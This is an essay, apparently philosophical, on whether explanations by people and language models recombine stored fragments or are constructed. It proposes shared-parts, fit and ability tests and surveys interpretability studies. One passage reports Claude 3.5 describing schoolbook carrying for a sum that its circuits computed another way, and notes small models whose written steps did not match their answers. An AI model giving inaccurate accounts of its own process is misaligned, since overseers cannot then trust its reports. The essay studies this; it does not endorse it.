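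Suppose two pupils know the same facts about meteors. The first writes that meteors are rocks from space, that people call them shooting stars, that they get very hot, and that air is a gas, which is all true and relevant. The second writes that the meteor compresses the air, then imagines a reader asking how that heats a rock. She realizes she has explained only why the air gets hot, so she searches her memory, recalls that hot things warm what they touch, and adds that.

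Both pupils took every fact from memory, so the difference between them can't be that only one of them recombined. The narrower version of the argument needs only one explanation that somebody clearly worked out by putting learned pieces together, and the second pupil provides it. The difference between the pupils should still worry anyone who defends a language model by saying that people do the same, because people also write like the first pupil, and teachers spend years trying to get pupils to stop.

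### Does "recombine" keep its meaning?

A critic can object that the argument uses "recombine" for three different things, and that its meaning shifts from a harmless one in line 1 to a damning one in line 4. Fraser swapped one noun for another, diSessa's students applied an old idea to a new situation, and the parrot charge is about words that tend to occur together.

This objection succeeds against anyone who uses "recombine" so loosely, but we can avoid it by keeping to the earlier definition, which leaves open how the explainer chooses the fragments. If the fragments are about the size of "a gas gets hotter when it compresses", the second pupil recombined in this sense, and line 4 follows with the word used in the same sense.

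The critic may reply that she meant *haphazard* joining all along. If so, line 1 is false of the second pupil, and the argument doesn't count against her charge. But then she can't support the charge by pointing out that the pieces are old.

### Pieces that come from experience

People connect the word "hot" with burnt fingers, and they learn about effort and resistance by pushing things. A model trained only on text has no such experience to connect with its words. Some critics regard this as the real difference between human and machine recombination, and it is close to Bender's view that the training data contain forms without meanings.

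However, much of what people use to explain things is second-hand. Nobody has felt a single gas molecule hit a rock, and the modeller got her picture of gases from a teacher or a book. The critic can answer that the modeller understands this picture only because she has seen balls bounce off rackets. The critic may be right, but then the fault is in the fragments, not in recombining them. A robot that had pushed and lifted things could recombine what it learned without this fault. The objection may therefore be a good reason to doubt that language models construct explanations, but it does not refute line 4.

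Experience doesn't guarantee that the pieces fit, either. The wrong answer about the vacuum cleaner draws on a lifetime of pushing against things.

### People check what they put together

A person who joins two ideas can notice that the result makes no sense and throw it away. This is a more serious objection, because checking seems to be much of what separates the second pupil from the first. But people often fail to check. Rozenblit and Keil's participants apparently noticed the gaps only when they had to write down the steps. Research on cryptomnesia shows that checking where an idea came from also takes effort. In experiments by Marsh, Landau and Hicks that Elliman describes, people plagiarized less when told to check their sources carefully, and more when they were short of time. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarizes a study by McCabe and colleagues, who likewise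 concluded that the errors come from a failure of systematic decision processes. Even when Stark and colleagues offered people money for avoiding plagiarism, 92 per cent presented at least one old idea as new.

Even if people checked everything, they would still be recombining when they joined some pieces, found that they didn't fit and tried others. SWALE, the program that explained the racehorse's death, did this when it rejected the idea that Swale had killed himself. So anyone who raises this objection accepts line 4 and adds a requirement for explainers beyond recombining. This requirement is plausible, but we need evidence about a particular language model to tell whether that model meets it. The small models that Zhao and colleagues trained on letter puzzles evidently didn't meet it.

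### Somebody had to go first

If every explanation consisted of pieces of earlier explanations, there could never have been a first one, so line 1 is false if we apply it to everyone who ever lived. The narrower version of the argument still holds because it relies only on the second pupil.

The first explainers didn't have to start from nothing, though. On diSessa's account, people acquire their small ideas about effort and blocking from ordinary experience, so the first explainers could have had these ideas before anyone explained anything. Saying "The branch broke because you pulled it" takes little more than such ideas. Explanations could have grown out of remarks like this gradually, as French grew out of Latin, without a clear first one.

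A critic could still reserve the word "construction" for people like Newton, who added a law nobody already knew, but that standard can't support a contrast between people and language models. It would also exclude a mechanic who uses what he learned at trade school to work out why an engine stalls, and almost everyone else on an ordinary day.

### How far the argument goes

If the argument that human explainers recombine too works, a critic can't dismiss a language model's explanation merely because its pieces came from the training data. But the argument doesn't show that the model constructed the explanation. The matcher, who strung sentences together by the words they shared, also recombined, and that doesn't show he constructed one. Similarly, Joseph Conrad's work shows that someone who learns English as an adult can write great novels in it, but it gives us no reason to think that any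 other late learner has. A defender who claims that a model constructed an explanation needs evidence about that model, and so does a critic who claims that it didn't.

One could also reject line 3 and maintain that recombining does not count as constructing. On this view, hardly anyone has ever constructed an explanation. The view is consistent, but it makes the word "construct" nearly useless. Teachers would still need to distinguish the pupil who memorized the paragraph from the one who worked it out, and they would need another word for what the second pupil did.

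### Two mistakes in comparing people with models

Suppose a language model explains how a zipper works, and a critic finds a missing step and concludes that the model was only repeating words. Many people would fail by that standard too. So would the annotators of *WorldTree V2*, who left the meteor out of their explanation of why the air in front of a meteor gets hot. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, because a complete one would require knowing every relevant variable and condition. A fairer comparison gives people and models the same questions and marks them in the same way. But a person's failure to explain something doesn't show that a model can explain it, and the model's own failures still count.

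The opposite mistake is to assume that similar answers have similar causes. The four pupils handed in identical paragraphs that they had produced in four different ways. Shared errors can be even more misleading than shared successes, because they seem to reveal the method. Suppose a model answers that a vacuum cleaner's motor works harder when a hand covers the nozzle. The model may have the same intuitive idea of effort and resistance as diSessa's students, but it could also be reciting its training text, since people may well have written this answer down many times. When two people make the same mistake, we have some reason to suspect a common cause, since they have similar brains and similar experience of pushing against things. We can't assume this of a language model, so we have to vary the questions or look inside the model to find out where its answer came from.

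## Tests that could separate recombining from constructing

Recombining and constructing can produce identical answers, so a test for construction needs more than one answer. Philosophers of language faced the same difficulty in the 1980s, when they tried to say how knowing the rules of a language differs from having memorized all its sentences. Their solution suggests one way to distinguish recombining from constructing. We could also check whether an explanation changes when the case does, or what else the explainer can do.

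### A hundred sentences or 21 principles

In *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge* (1981; reprinted in Bermúdez's 2006 anthology *Philosophy of Psychology*), Gareth Evans describes a tiny language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. "Fa" means that John is bald, "Fb" that Harry is bald, and "Ga" that John is happy.

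One speaker might know this language as a list of 100 sentences with their meanings. Another might know 21 principles: ten that each identify the person a name stands for, ten that each give the condition under which a predicate applies, and one stating that a sentence is true if its predicate applies to the person named. Both speakers give every sentence the same meaning, so we can't tell them apart by asking what the sentences mean.

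Evans thinks the two speakers differ in what causes their responses. The speaker with principles has a single inner state, her knowledge of "a", that helps cause her responses to all ten sentences containing that name, while the speaker with the list has ten unconnected states. A full account of what happens in their brains would settle which speaker is which, but Evans argues that even without one, how people learn and lose the language can give us good evidence.

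Suppose a speaker understands every sentence made from five names and the predicates F, G, H, I and J. She then hears a new name, f, in just two sentences, "Ff" and "Gf", and the circumstances make their meanings clear. If she knows principles for combining names and predicates, she should now understand "Hf", "If" and "Jf" without having heard them. If she has only memorized a list of sentences and their meanings, there is no reason to expect her to understand these three, or any others. Evans adds that understanding them wouldn't strictly rule out memorization, since they might already have been on her list, but it would make that explanation extremely implausible.

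Loss can be just as revealing. If someone forgets what "Fa" means and at the same moment loses every other sentence containing "a", she probably had one piece of knowledge about "a" and lost it. Suppose instead that ten of 100 independent entries vanished at random. Only 20 sets of ten sentences share a name or a predicate, so the chance of losing exactly such a set is

20 / 17,310,309,456,440, or about one in 866 billion.

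This calculation assumes independence. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes a case from Martin Davies in which that assumption fails. He imagined a speaker who stores the plain list in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that depend on two kinds of nutrient. If one nutrient runs along the rows and the other along the columns, a single blocked supply can wipe out all ten sentences with the same name. A speaker with principles would show exactly the same pattern of losses, but here the pattern comes from the layout of the nutrient supply rather than from what the cells contain.

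Davies therefore proposed looking at *revision* as well. Suppose both speakers learn that "a" now stands for Tom. The speaker with principles changes one principle, which changes the meaning of all ten sentences. The speaker with the grid has to correct ten cells, and the nutrients can't correct them.

Revision can even distinguish a speaker with 21 principles from one with 20. A third speaker might have no general rule for combining names with predicates and instead have the rule built into what she knows about each predicate. If the language changed so that "Fa" meant that John *used to be* bald, "Ga" that he used to be happy, and so on, she would need ten revisions, while the speaker with the general rule would need one. Davies asks in the title of his 1987 paper whether a 5 per cent difference like this can matter. Shea (2023) draws a related distinction between computations that are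 specific to a particular content and computations that are not. The general combining rule is not content-specific, because it works the same way for every name and predicate.

### One part in many explanations

The same idea applies to explanations. An explainer passes the *shared-parts test* if many of her explanations depend on one stored item, so that losing it spoils them all and revising it changes them all to match.

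Suppose the pupils who explained the hot meteor can also explain why a bicycle pump gets warm and why diesel fuel ignites without a spark. Their teacher now adds that a gas gets hotter only when something compresses it *quickly*, because if the compression is slow enough, the heat escapes as fast as it builds up. The linker revises one stored fact, while a reciter with a separate paragraph for each topic needs three corrections. After that one revision, the linker no longer says that a pump gets warm when somebody pushes the handle very slowly.

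The best argument for this test is that an explainer can use a shared part to answer questions beyond the one she was asked. If the linker learns that a refrigerator compresses a gas, she can explain why the coils at the back are warm, while the reciter would first need to read a book about refrigerators. The linker is like Evans's speaker, who understands "Hf" without having heard it.

But the matcher passes too. He has one copy of the sentence about compressed gases and uses it whenever the words call it up, so if he lost it, his answers about meteors, pumps and engines would all suffer. Critics who call language models parrots already say that the models reuse shared parts, so finding those parts in a model won't persuade them otherwise. The test separates reciting from everything else but doesn't distinguish the matcher from the linker.

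Somebody who understands a great deal can fail a test that removes a remembered fact and checks whether their explanations get worse. A physicist may remember that compression heats a gas and also be able to work it out from her picture of moving molecules. If she forgot the fact, she could derive it again, and none of her explanations would suffer. A defender of the test can reply that she should still have to revise both the fact and the picture if she learned that they were wrong. This is a good reason to prefer testing whether people revise their explanations after a correction over testing whether their explanations suffer when they lose a fact.

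*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why there shouldn't be a version of the nutrient story for revision. A clerk could look after the grid and respond to any correction by finding the same name in other cells and correcting those too. All ten sentences would then change together, although the speaker still stores a list. One could answer that the clerk treats the name as a common element, so clerk and grid together are more than a list. On this view, the structure is real but lies in how the system maintains its store. That seems right, so we can't conclude much from the store alone.

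Crispin Wright raised another objection, that such patterns might show sensitivity to the forms of words rather than their meanings. Alexander Miller replied that a theory that must deliver the right meanings for sentences is a theory of meaning, whatever its individual principles mention. Miller's reply helps classify theories, but it would hardly satisfy Bender, who doubts that language models have access to meanings at all.

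Evans didn't think that a speaker *believes* the 21 principles. He compared a person with a rat that avoids a food after being sick from it. Avoiding the food is all the rat's "belief" does. A person who believes that a food is poisonous may avoid it too, but she can use that belief for any project she has. She may keep the food away from her family, serve it to an enemy, or eat a little every day to build up resistance. Knowledge of the 21 principles is closer to the rat's state, because it serves only for speaking and understanding that language. A pupil could store a fact about gases in the same way, and use it in fifty exam answers without it affecting anything else the pupil does.

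### Changing the case

The *fit test* checks how the parts of an explanation fit together. We change one fact about the case and ask for the explanation again. The explainer passes if the parts that depended on that fact change and the rest stay the same.

| New case | What should happen to the pupils' paragraph |
|---|---|
| A rock falls towards the Moon | The account no longer applies, because there is hardly any air to compress |
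| A meteor enters the atmosphere of Mars | "Air" becomes "carbon dioxide", and the rest stays |
| A hailstone falls from a cloud | The account no longer explains anything, because a hailstone doesn't get hot |
| The meteor is made of iron instead of stone | Nothing changes |
| The meteor falls on a Tuesday | Nothing changes |

The hailstone is the most interesting case. It falls through air, it compresses the air ahead of it a little, and air is a gas. Nothing in the three sentences indicates that the outcome should be different. The missing condition is speed. When a moving object brings the air in front of it to a halt, that air warms by roughly

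v² / 2c degrees,

where v is the object's speed in metres per second and c, the heat needed to warm a kilogram of air by one degree, is about 1,000 joules. For a hailstone falling at 30 metres per second, this comes to less than half a degree. For a meteor at 20 kilometres per second, it comes to 200,000 degrees. Real air never gets that hot, because its molecules break apart and absorb much of the energy, but the comparison is clear enough.

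The linker changes her answer for the Moon and for Mars. If she has only the sentences she started with, however, she will say that the hailstone gets hot. The modeller will not, because a racket that hardly moves adds hardly any speed to the ball. So sensitivity to fit isn't something that an explainer either has or lacks, and we could score it as

(share of relevant changes that alter the explanation) − (share of irrelevant changes that alter it).

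The linker gets 2/3 − 0/2, or about 0.67. The reciter writes the same paragraph every time and gets 0 − 0 = 0. Someone who invents a new story for every question gets 1 − 1 = 0. The matcher is likely to lose points on the iron meteor, since "iron" may bring up a sentence about rust. Even when a score is high, we still have to check that the right parts changed in the right way.

The fit test has a major advantage over the shared-parts test because it addresses the critics' claim that the stitching is haphazard. If it were, removing the air from the case would not be particularly likely to remove compressed air from the explanation. An explanation that would have been the same whatever the facts were could be right only by coincidence.

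We can run a related test without changing the case. The annotators' explanation of the hot meteor accounted for the hot air but not for how the heat reaches the rock. We could show an explainer this version and ask whether anything is missing. A reciter who knows the complete paragraph would notice the gap, but he would notice any other deleted sentence just as easily. To distinguish him from a linker, we could add a useless remark to the paragraph he memorizes, such as that people call meteors shooting stars, and later delete that remark instead of the step about heat. A linker should notice a gap only when the step about heat is gone. Failing to notice that gap is weaker evidence, since most readers supply the step themselves.

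Block's look-up machine is a hard case for the fit test because it would always give the right answer without choosing any of the parts itself. Right answers are therefore evidence of sensitivity but don't prove it, and the evidence is stronger when it is less likely that someone prepared the answers in advance.

Looking inside the explainer can provide further evidence. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether these models work with inner representations or only by memorization and table look-up. In his terms, a system represents a feature if four conditions hold:

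- some inner state carries information about the feature,
- the system can exploit this information,
- exploiting it makes possible behaviour that withstands small changes in the circumstances,
- the state helps to cause that behaviour.

We can check by altering the inner state and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match what the state is supposed to stand for. For example, if an explainer has a state that stands for the presence of air, we could switch it off and ask the same question about an ordinary meteor. The explanation should then no longer mention compressed air.

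A wrong answer can mislead us too. Suppose a pupil believes that the Moon has a thick atmosphere and explains in detail why a rock falling towards it heats up. Her explanation doesn't change when the facts do, but she is responding to the facts as she believes them to be. Yetman similarly argues that someone who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round gets lost every time but is still using a map. To avoid misjudging the pupil, we can tell her that the Moon has almost no air and then ask her again.

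### What the explainer can do

The philosopher Alison Hills holds that understanding why something is so consists largely of abilities. If q is the reason why p, somebody who understands why p can, in suitable circumstances:

1. follow another person's explanation of why p,
2. explain why p in her own words,
3. conclude that p from the information that q,
4. draw the corresponding conclusion, p′, from q′ in a similar case,
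5. give the explanation q when told that p,
6. give the corresponding explanation, q′, when told that p′.

For the meteor, p is that the meteor gets hot and q is that it compresses the air ahead of it, which then heats the meteor. In the similar case, p′ could be that diesel fuel ignites and q′ that a piston compresses the air around it. Hills calls these abilities together *cognitive control*. To grasp the relationship between p and q is to be able to work with it in both directions and apply it to new cases. An explainer passes the *ability test* if she can do the things on the list.

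The case for this test starts from people who know a reason but can't use it. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, repeats a standard example in which a child hears that faulty wiring caused a house fire. The child knows why the house burned down, but can't explain how wiring starts a fire. If you asked him whether a house with sound wiring would have burned, or what might have gone wrong in a barn with an old heater, he would have to guess. He seems to lack abilities rather than another fact about this fire, since he would have the same trouble with the next fact he was told.

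Hills's list is about thinking and talking. *Explanation, understanding, and control* (Smith, 2014) gives a rival account, in which understanding why something is so requires being able to form rational intentions based on the explanation, across a range of conceivable conditions. Someone who understands why diesel fuel ignites might decide to warm the air in the cylinder before starting the engine on a cold morning, which is what a glow plug does. This requirement would exclude a pupil whose fact about gases is stored like the rat's "belief" and comes up only in exams. It may be too strict for subjects such as the death of a star, where it is hard to think of anything one could sensibly intend to do.

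A person can have an ability and be unable to use it. Suppose the modeller sits her exam in a language she barely speaks. She has worked out why the meteor gets hot, but she knows only a few stock sentences, so she can't explain it in her own words. Hills can reply that these are not suitable circumstances, just as a good swimmer sitting on a train still has the ability to swim. That reply is fair, but it makes the test harder to fail, because a defender of any explainer can blame a failure on the circumstances. The defender should have to name circumstances in which the explainer would succeed, so that we can try them.

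### The pupils again

Assume that each of the four pupils knows only what has been described so far.

| Pupil | Shared parts | Fit | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciter | Fails, since the paragraph answers one question | Fails, since he gives the same paragraph for the Moon | Can say why the meteor gets hot, but little more |
| Matcher | Passes, since one sentence serves in many answers | Fails, since his answer follows the words | As for the reciter, plus some lucky answers about similar cases |
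| Linker | Passes | Passes for the Moon and Mars, fails for the hailstone | Passes where her stored facts apply |
| Modeller | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The shared-parts test counts the matcher as constructing an explanation but not the reciter, which is too lenient for anyone who thinks the matcher's good answer was luck. The fit test and the ability test both count the linker but not the matcher, although the linker doesn't fully pass either.

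That leaves the matcher with far richer statistics, whose answers are good too often to be luck. We can ask him about the Moon in words he is unlikely to have seen used about it, such as "a boulder dropping onto a body with no gaseous envelope". If he starts talking about compressed air, he was following the words. If his answers keep following the facts however we word the question, we can no longer say that shared words determine what he writes. He may have acquired this skill by collecting statistics about sentences, but that doesn't settle how he uses it.

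### Luck, habit and memory

The pupils are tidy cases. Three less tidy ones put more pressure on the tests.

A *lucky assembler* writes 20 true sentences on cards, shuffles them and lays out three, which happen to be the pupils' paragraph in the right order. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to lay out three cards in order, so the chance of this is 1 in 6,840. If she copies the sentences down without another thought, she has a good explanation that nobody constructed. If she instead checks whether each layout explains the hot meteor, and reshuffles until one does, the layouts still come up by chance, but she keeps one because it fits. I think most people would then credit her with constructing the explanation, even though she needs 6,840 attempts on average. So producing combinations at random doesn't rule out construction, as long as something other than chance determines which ones are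 kept.

A quick answer can still pass the fit test, as the *automatic expert* shows. A mechanic who has repaired diesel engines for thirty years hears that one won't start on cold mornings and immediately says, without any conscious reasoning, that the glow plugs have failed. Because the fault is so common, she is probably recalling a connection she has used hundreds of times. If so, she deserves credit for knowing the answer but not for working it out today. If the owner adds that the engine also fails on hot afternoons, she may say just as quickly that the fuel pump is the likelier cause. That answer passes the fit test because it follows the details closely. If she still blames the glow plugs, she is only reciting. She may also be bad at explaining in her own words, which is on Hills's list, but very good at finding the right cause in a new engine.

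The *discoverer who recites* is the hardest case. Suppose the modeller becomes a lecturer and gives the same paragraph about meteors every autumn. The first time, she worked it out. By the tenth year, she is thinking about something else while she says it. She still has every ability on Hills's list and could handle the hailstone if asked, but on this occasion she is reciting, just as the reciter did.

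Constructing an explanation is therefore an event, while understanding is a lasting state. A person can understand something for decades and construct an explanation of it only once. In old age, she can also recite an explanation that she constructed herself but no longer understands. The ability test measures understanding, so it can show that someone could construct an explanation, but not that she constructed this one.

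The fit test has a problem here as well. If the lecture had been about the Moon, the lecturer would have given a different explanation, so she appears to pass even while she is thinking about lunch. But her answer would have changed only because the unfamiliar topic would have made her stop reciting and start thinking. She can adapt her explanation, but she isn't using that ability. To find out what she is doing now, we need a change that only someone paying attention would notice. We might begin a question exactly as students always do and mention the Moon in the last few words. If she has already started on the compressed air, we know she is reciting.

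### Could more stored patterns pass every test?

A determined critic can attribute every success to stored patterns. If the explainer gets the Moon right, the critic can say she had stored a pattern for places without air, and if she gets the hailstone right, that she had stored another for slow objects. The critic can say the same if she notices a missing step. On this view, no result could show that someone constructed an explanation, because more stored patterns could always account for it.

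The objection is correct about any fixed set of questions, since someone who knew them in advance could prepare an answer to each. Evans conceded as much when he said that understanding new sentences doesn't strictly refute the hypothesis of a stored list. But a hypothesis that can be defended only by adding an entry to the list after each result is a bad one, and the additions can't continue forever, because nobody can store an answer to every possible question.

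The critic can avoid running out of patterns by making them more general. One pattern might be to find the condition each step requires and check whether it holds in this case. Someone applying it to the first of the pupils' sentences would check whether there is any air to compress. The pattern would work for the Moon and for many cases unrelated to meteors. But an explainer who has stored this pattern and can follow it has the sensitivity to fit that the critic wanted to deny, even if she learned it at school. So the critic has to choose between specific patterns, which fail on some new case, and general ones, whose use the tests are meant to detect.

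An account that mentions only what an explainer has stored is also incomplete, whether the explainer is a person or a machine. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, a tortoise accepts two premises but won't draw the conclusion until Achilles writes down a further premise, that if the first two are true then so is the conclusion. The tortoise accepts this too, then demands another premise of the same kind, and they never reach the conclusion. The same thing happens to an explainer who needs a stored pattern to tell her when to use each stored pattern. At some point she has to use one without consulting another. In Evans's terms, the speaker with principles still has to put a name and a predicate together.

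Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, reject the critic's demand and define understanding a subject as answering questions about it well. They imagine drawing questions at random from the subject and require an average score above a pass mark, such as 0.7 out of 1, and a very low probability of a ridiculous answer, such as 0.001. They follow the philosopher C. S. Peirce in holding that two concepts with the same practical consequences are the same concept, so in their view inspecting an agent's inner workings tells us nothing further about whether it understands.

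Their standard takes many questions to test. If an agent gives ridiculous answers with probability 0.001, the chance of seeing none in n questions is 0.999^n, which falls below 5 per cent only when n reaches about 3,000. Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out that asking for explanations can reduce the number of questions needed, because an explanation of one answer implies answers to many similar questions. For example, someone who explains how she carried the one in a sum has told us how she would do other sums. But this works only if the explainer follows her own explanation. The small models that Zhao and colleagues trained on letter puzzles sometimes did not, writing out the correct steps and then giving the wrong answer.

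This view resolves the regress because the number of patterns an agent has stored doesn't matter if it answers well across the whole subject. It has some merit as an account of understanding, but it can't be right as an account of construction. The lecturer answers every question about meteors equally well in the year she works out the paragraph and in the year she recites it, even though she constructs the explanation only in the first.

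### A line, a scale or several scales

None of the tests draws a sharp line between recombining and constructing. A stored item can serve two explanations or two hundred. An explainer can respond to the absence of air but not to speed, or have only four of Hills's six abilities. Any pass mark would therefore be our choice.

Wei builds a formal logic around a single scale of standards for understanding why something is so, each of which includes the ones below it. The first standard corresponds to a minimal grasp of the reason. The second is everyday understanding, some higher standard is the scientist's, and ideal understanding means meeting every standard. Which standard matters depends on the occasion. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round understands well enough for a classroom but not for an astrophysics seminar. The child understands just as much in both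 settings, but the seminar's standard is higher.

Wei also connects everyday understanding with having a higher-order explanation, which is an explanation of why the original one explains. The reciter has none. The linker can say that each of her sentences supplies what the next one needs, and the modeller can also say why compression heats a gas. This scale ranks the three in the order we would expect.

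Wei's logic also has a sensible rule about vague explanations. An investigator who says a forest fire was started by "lightning, arson, a campfire or a power line" may well have included the right answer, but hasn't identified the cause. Joining two explanations with "or" therefore produces one with a lower grade than either, unless one of them already has the lowest possible grade, in which case the combination has it too. Without a rule like this, a pupil could do well at explaining heat by always answering "compression, friction, sunlight or electricity".

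Wei leaves open what makes one standard more demanding than another. It might be how specific the explanation is, how well it connects with other knowledge, or how well it holds up when the case changes. These need not go together, and neither do the three tests:

- The matcher has widely shared parts and no sensitivity to fit.
- A meteor specialist might handle every change of planet, speed and material, and never realize that the same physics warms a bicycle pump. She has sensitivity to fit, but her parts serve only one topic.
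- The mechanic may find the right cause in every engine and be unable to explain it in her own words.
- The lecturer has all the abilities and isn't using them.

The scales in these tests are at least partly independent. Between the specialist and the matcher, one does better on fit and the other on shared parts, so it isn't clear which is closer to constructing explanations. We could add up their scores, but the result would depend on how we weighted the scales, and the tests give us no basis for choosing weights. We can safely rank one explainer above another only if she does at least as well on every scale and better on at least one. By that rule, the modeller ranks above the linker, but the matcher and the specialist can't be ranked against each other.

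Shared parts, abilities and sensitivity to fit aren't equally important for deciding whether someone constructed an explanation. Shared parts don't settle it either way, since the matcher has them and a specialist who works out one explanation from scratch may not. The abilities show what someone could do. Only sensitivity to fit, exercised while she is producing the explanation, bears directly on whether she worked out that particular one.

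### Dropping the contrast

If the tests measure different things and none of them gives a dividing line between recombining and constructing, perhaps we should stop asking which one an explainer did. Recombining describes where the parts of an explanation came from, and constructing describes how the explainer came to put them together. An explainer can do both at once, as the linker did.

Critics and defenders of language models can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to use the word "constructing". Leyton-Brown and Shoham describe a similar dispute over whether understanding requires a model of the world, in which one person asserts that it does, another asserts that it doesn't, and they might as well then "go have lunch". A report that a system changed its explanation in, say, 80 per cent of the relevant cases and 5 per cent of the irrelevant ones is more informative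 than a verdict on whether it "really" constructs anything, and both sides could check it.

I find this convincing about the contrast, but less so about the word "construct". We still have to decide whom to credit when an explanation turns out to be new and correct, and test scores don't settle that, because the lecturer scores equally well in both years. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil copied her homework is asking what happened one evening last week. That question has an answer even if the teacher never finds out, and it is separate from how much the pupil understands.

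## Stored fragments and general procedures inside language models

We can't look inside a lecturer's head to see whether she is reciting, but researchers can read every number inside a neural network while it works, and can change some of them to see how the output changes. Much of the work in this field, called mechanistic interpretability, is a search for *circuits*, parts of a network that carry out an identifiable, reusable computation. If reciting and working things out are different kinds of process, they might use different mechanisms inside the network.

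### From a table to a procedure

At least one very small network has learned a general procedure for clock arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how Neel Nanda and colleagues trained it in 2023 to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 = 126 − 113 = 13. The researchers gave the network sums with their answers but no rules, and kept some sums back for testing.

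There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so memorizing them is feasible. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its score on the unseen ones jumped to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a late jump *grokking*, after Robert Heinlein's word for deep understanding.

The procedure it had found isn't the one that children learn. The network treats each number as a turn around a circle, so that 55 is 55/113 of a full turn. To add 71, it turns further by 71/113. Going past a full turn brings it back round automatically, which takes care of the "modulo" part. It does all this with sines and cosines, using formulas such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which need only multiplication and addition. It then gives each possible answer c a score:

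score(c) = sum over several k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here k is how many times faster than the basic circle a given circle turns. One circle isn't enough, because the cosine is nearly flat around its peak. A faster circle separates neighbouring answers but gives high scores to some distant ones. The trained network combined five speeds, but two are enough to show the idea, here k = 1 and k = 20 for the sum 55 + 71:

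| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.58 |

To find out when the network acquired this procedure, Nanda and colleagues switched off parts of it at different points in training. Switching off the circuit for turning showed how well the network did from memory, and switching off everything else showed how well the circuit did alone. The network first memorized answers, then built the circuit while still relying on memory, and finally lost the memorized answers. The test score jumped in this last phase, when the circuit already existed. The network lost the memorized answers because of *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters that favors getting the same results with smaller ones.

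Beckmann and Queloz also cite DeMoss and colleagues, who found that a network's internal complexity rises while it memorizes and falls as it generalizes. That makes sense for this task, because a full table of its 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits, while the rule fits on one line.

Reciting an answer and working it out were separate processes in this network, and the researchers could switch off one and keep the other. But the network was tiny and had a single task, and one short rule covered every case.

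### Adding one way and explaining another

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5, a full-sized commercial model. They asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal representation of Texas became active and helped produce "Austin", which would not have been needed if the model had simply recalled "Dallas" and "Austin" as a stored pair. When the researchers replaced that representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that the representation affected the answer. The model had joined two stored facts through a middle term, much as the linker joins compressed air to a hot meteor.

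According to Beckmann and Queloz, the model uses several routes at once to add 36 and 59. One estimates the sum at around 92, another computes the last digit, 5, and a third computes the last two digits, 95. Combining the results gives 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Beckmann and Queloz see some resemblance between carrying and the routes for the last digits. The model's account of its method was still wrong, because the schoolbook method works from right to left and includes no rough estimate.

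That account correctly explains why 36 and 59 make 95, but it is recited as an explanation of how the model arrived at 95. People describe their own adding this way, and such descriptions must appear many times in the training data. The model would presumably have given the same account whatever had happened inside it. The account therefore fails the fit test, because it doesn't depend on the facts it is supposed to explain.

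People also sometimes describe a method other than the one they used. Someone who adds 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1 may still describe carrying when a child asks how she did it. A model can have a general procedure for doing something but only a memorized text about how it is done, so we can't infer how it produces its explanation from finding the procedure in its circuits.

### Wrong answers built on right ones

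A model with separate machinery for memory and calculation could skip the calculation whenever it had a memorized answer. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, tested this by teaching small models wrong answers. They trained one model on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. They replaced 5 per cent of the answers with random numbers that differed from the correct ones in every digit, as in 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The correct sum is 5485, so the model could produce 7143 only by memorizing it.

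They focused on the first digit of the answer. By step 4,000 of training, the model gave the *correct* first digit for nearly all the corrupted sums, although it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000 it began switching to the wrong ones. By the end it reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly and still added new sums correctly.

Even then, the model added the numbers, working towards the right answer before overriding it in the last layer. Du and colleagues checked which digit the model would have given if it had stopped one layer early. For the corrupted sums, this was the correct digit about half the time and the memorized one about 10 per cent of the time. After the last layer, the figures were roughly 0 and 100 per cent.

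A second task shows that memory depended on the calculation. The models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen. A model that has memorized a wrong name as the answer doesn't need to identify Drew to produce it. Yet when Du and colleagues removed the information about Drew from the model's inner state, the model became considerably worse at producing the memorized name, though its ability to answer new questions correctly declined more.

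For the sums, researchers traced the override to individual neurons. The model had memorized 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, instead of the correct 7564. One neuron normally responds strongly to sums between 7000 and 9000, but its activation fell from 2.07 to 0.18 for this sum alone. Memorization had changed a small part of the calculation, which otherwise continued as before.

When this model sees 3536 + 4028, it calculates in earlier layers, then uses that calculation to recite in later ones. Models may not store ordinary explanations this way, because a memorized paragraph about meteors, unlike a wrong sum, usually doesn't contradict anything the model would otherwise compute. Du and colleagues also acknowledge that larger models might behave differently.

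### When a network needs its memories

Weight decay made the clock network better at new sums by clearing out what it had memorized, but it can also make a network worse at new combinations. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained image networks to add the values of three pictures. Most of the pictures were handwritten digits. Ten were characters from a collection of the world's alphabets, each assigned a value from 0 to 9, and each appeared exactly once in training. The test then put two of these characters together, which the networks had never seen.

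| Network | Test error without weight decay | Test error with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Values each picture separately, then adds | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Mixes the three pictures from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

With weight decay, the first network still did well on its training examples, with error rising only from 0.0004 to 0.0245. But this slight loss of memory made it much worse at new combinations. Memory isn't sufficient either, since the second network memorized the training examples about as well but could barely use them to handle new combinations.

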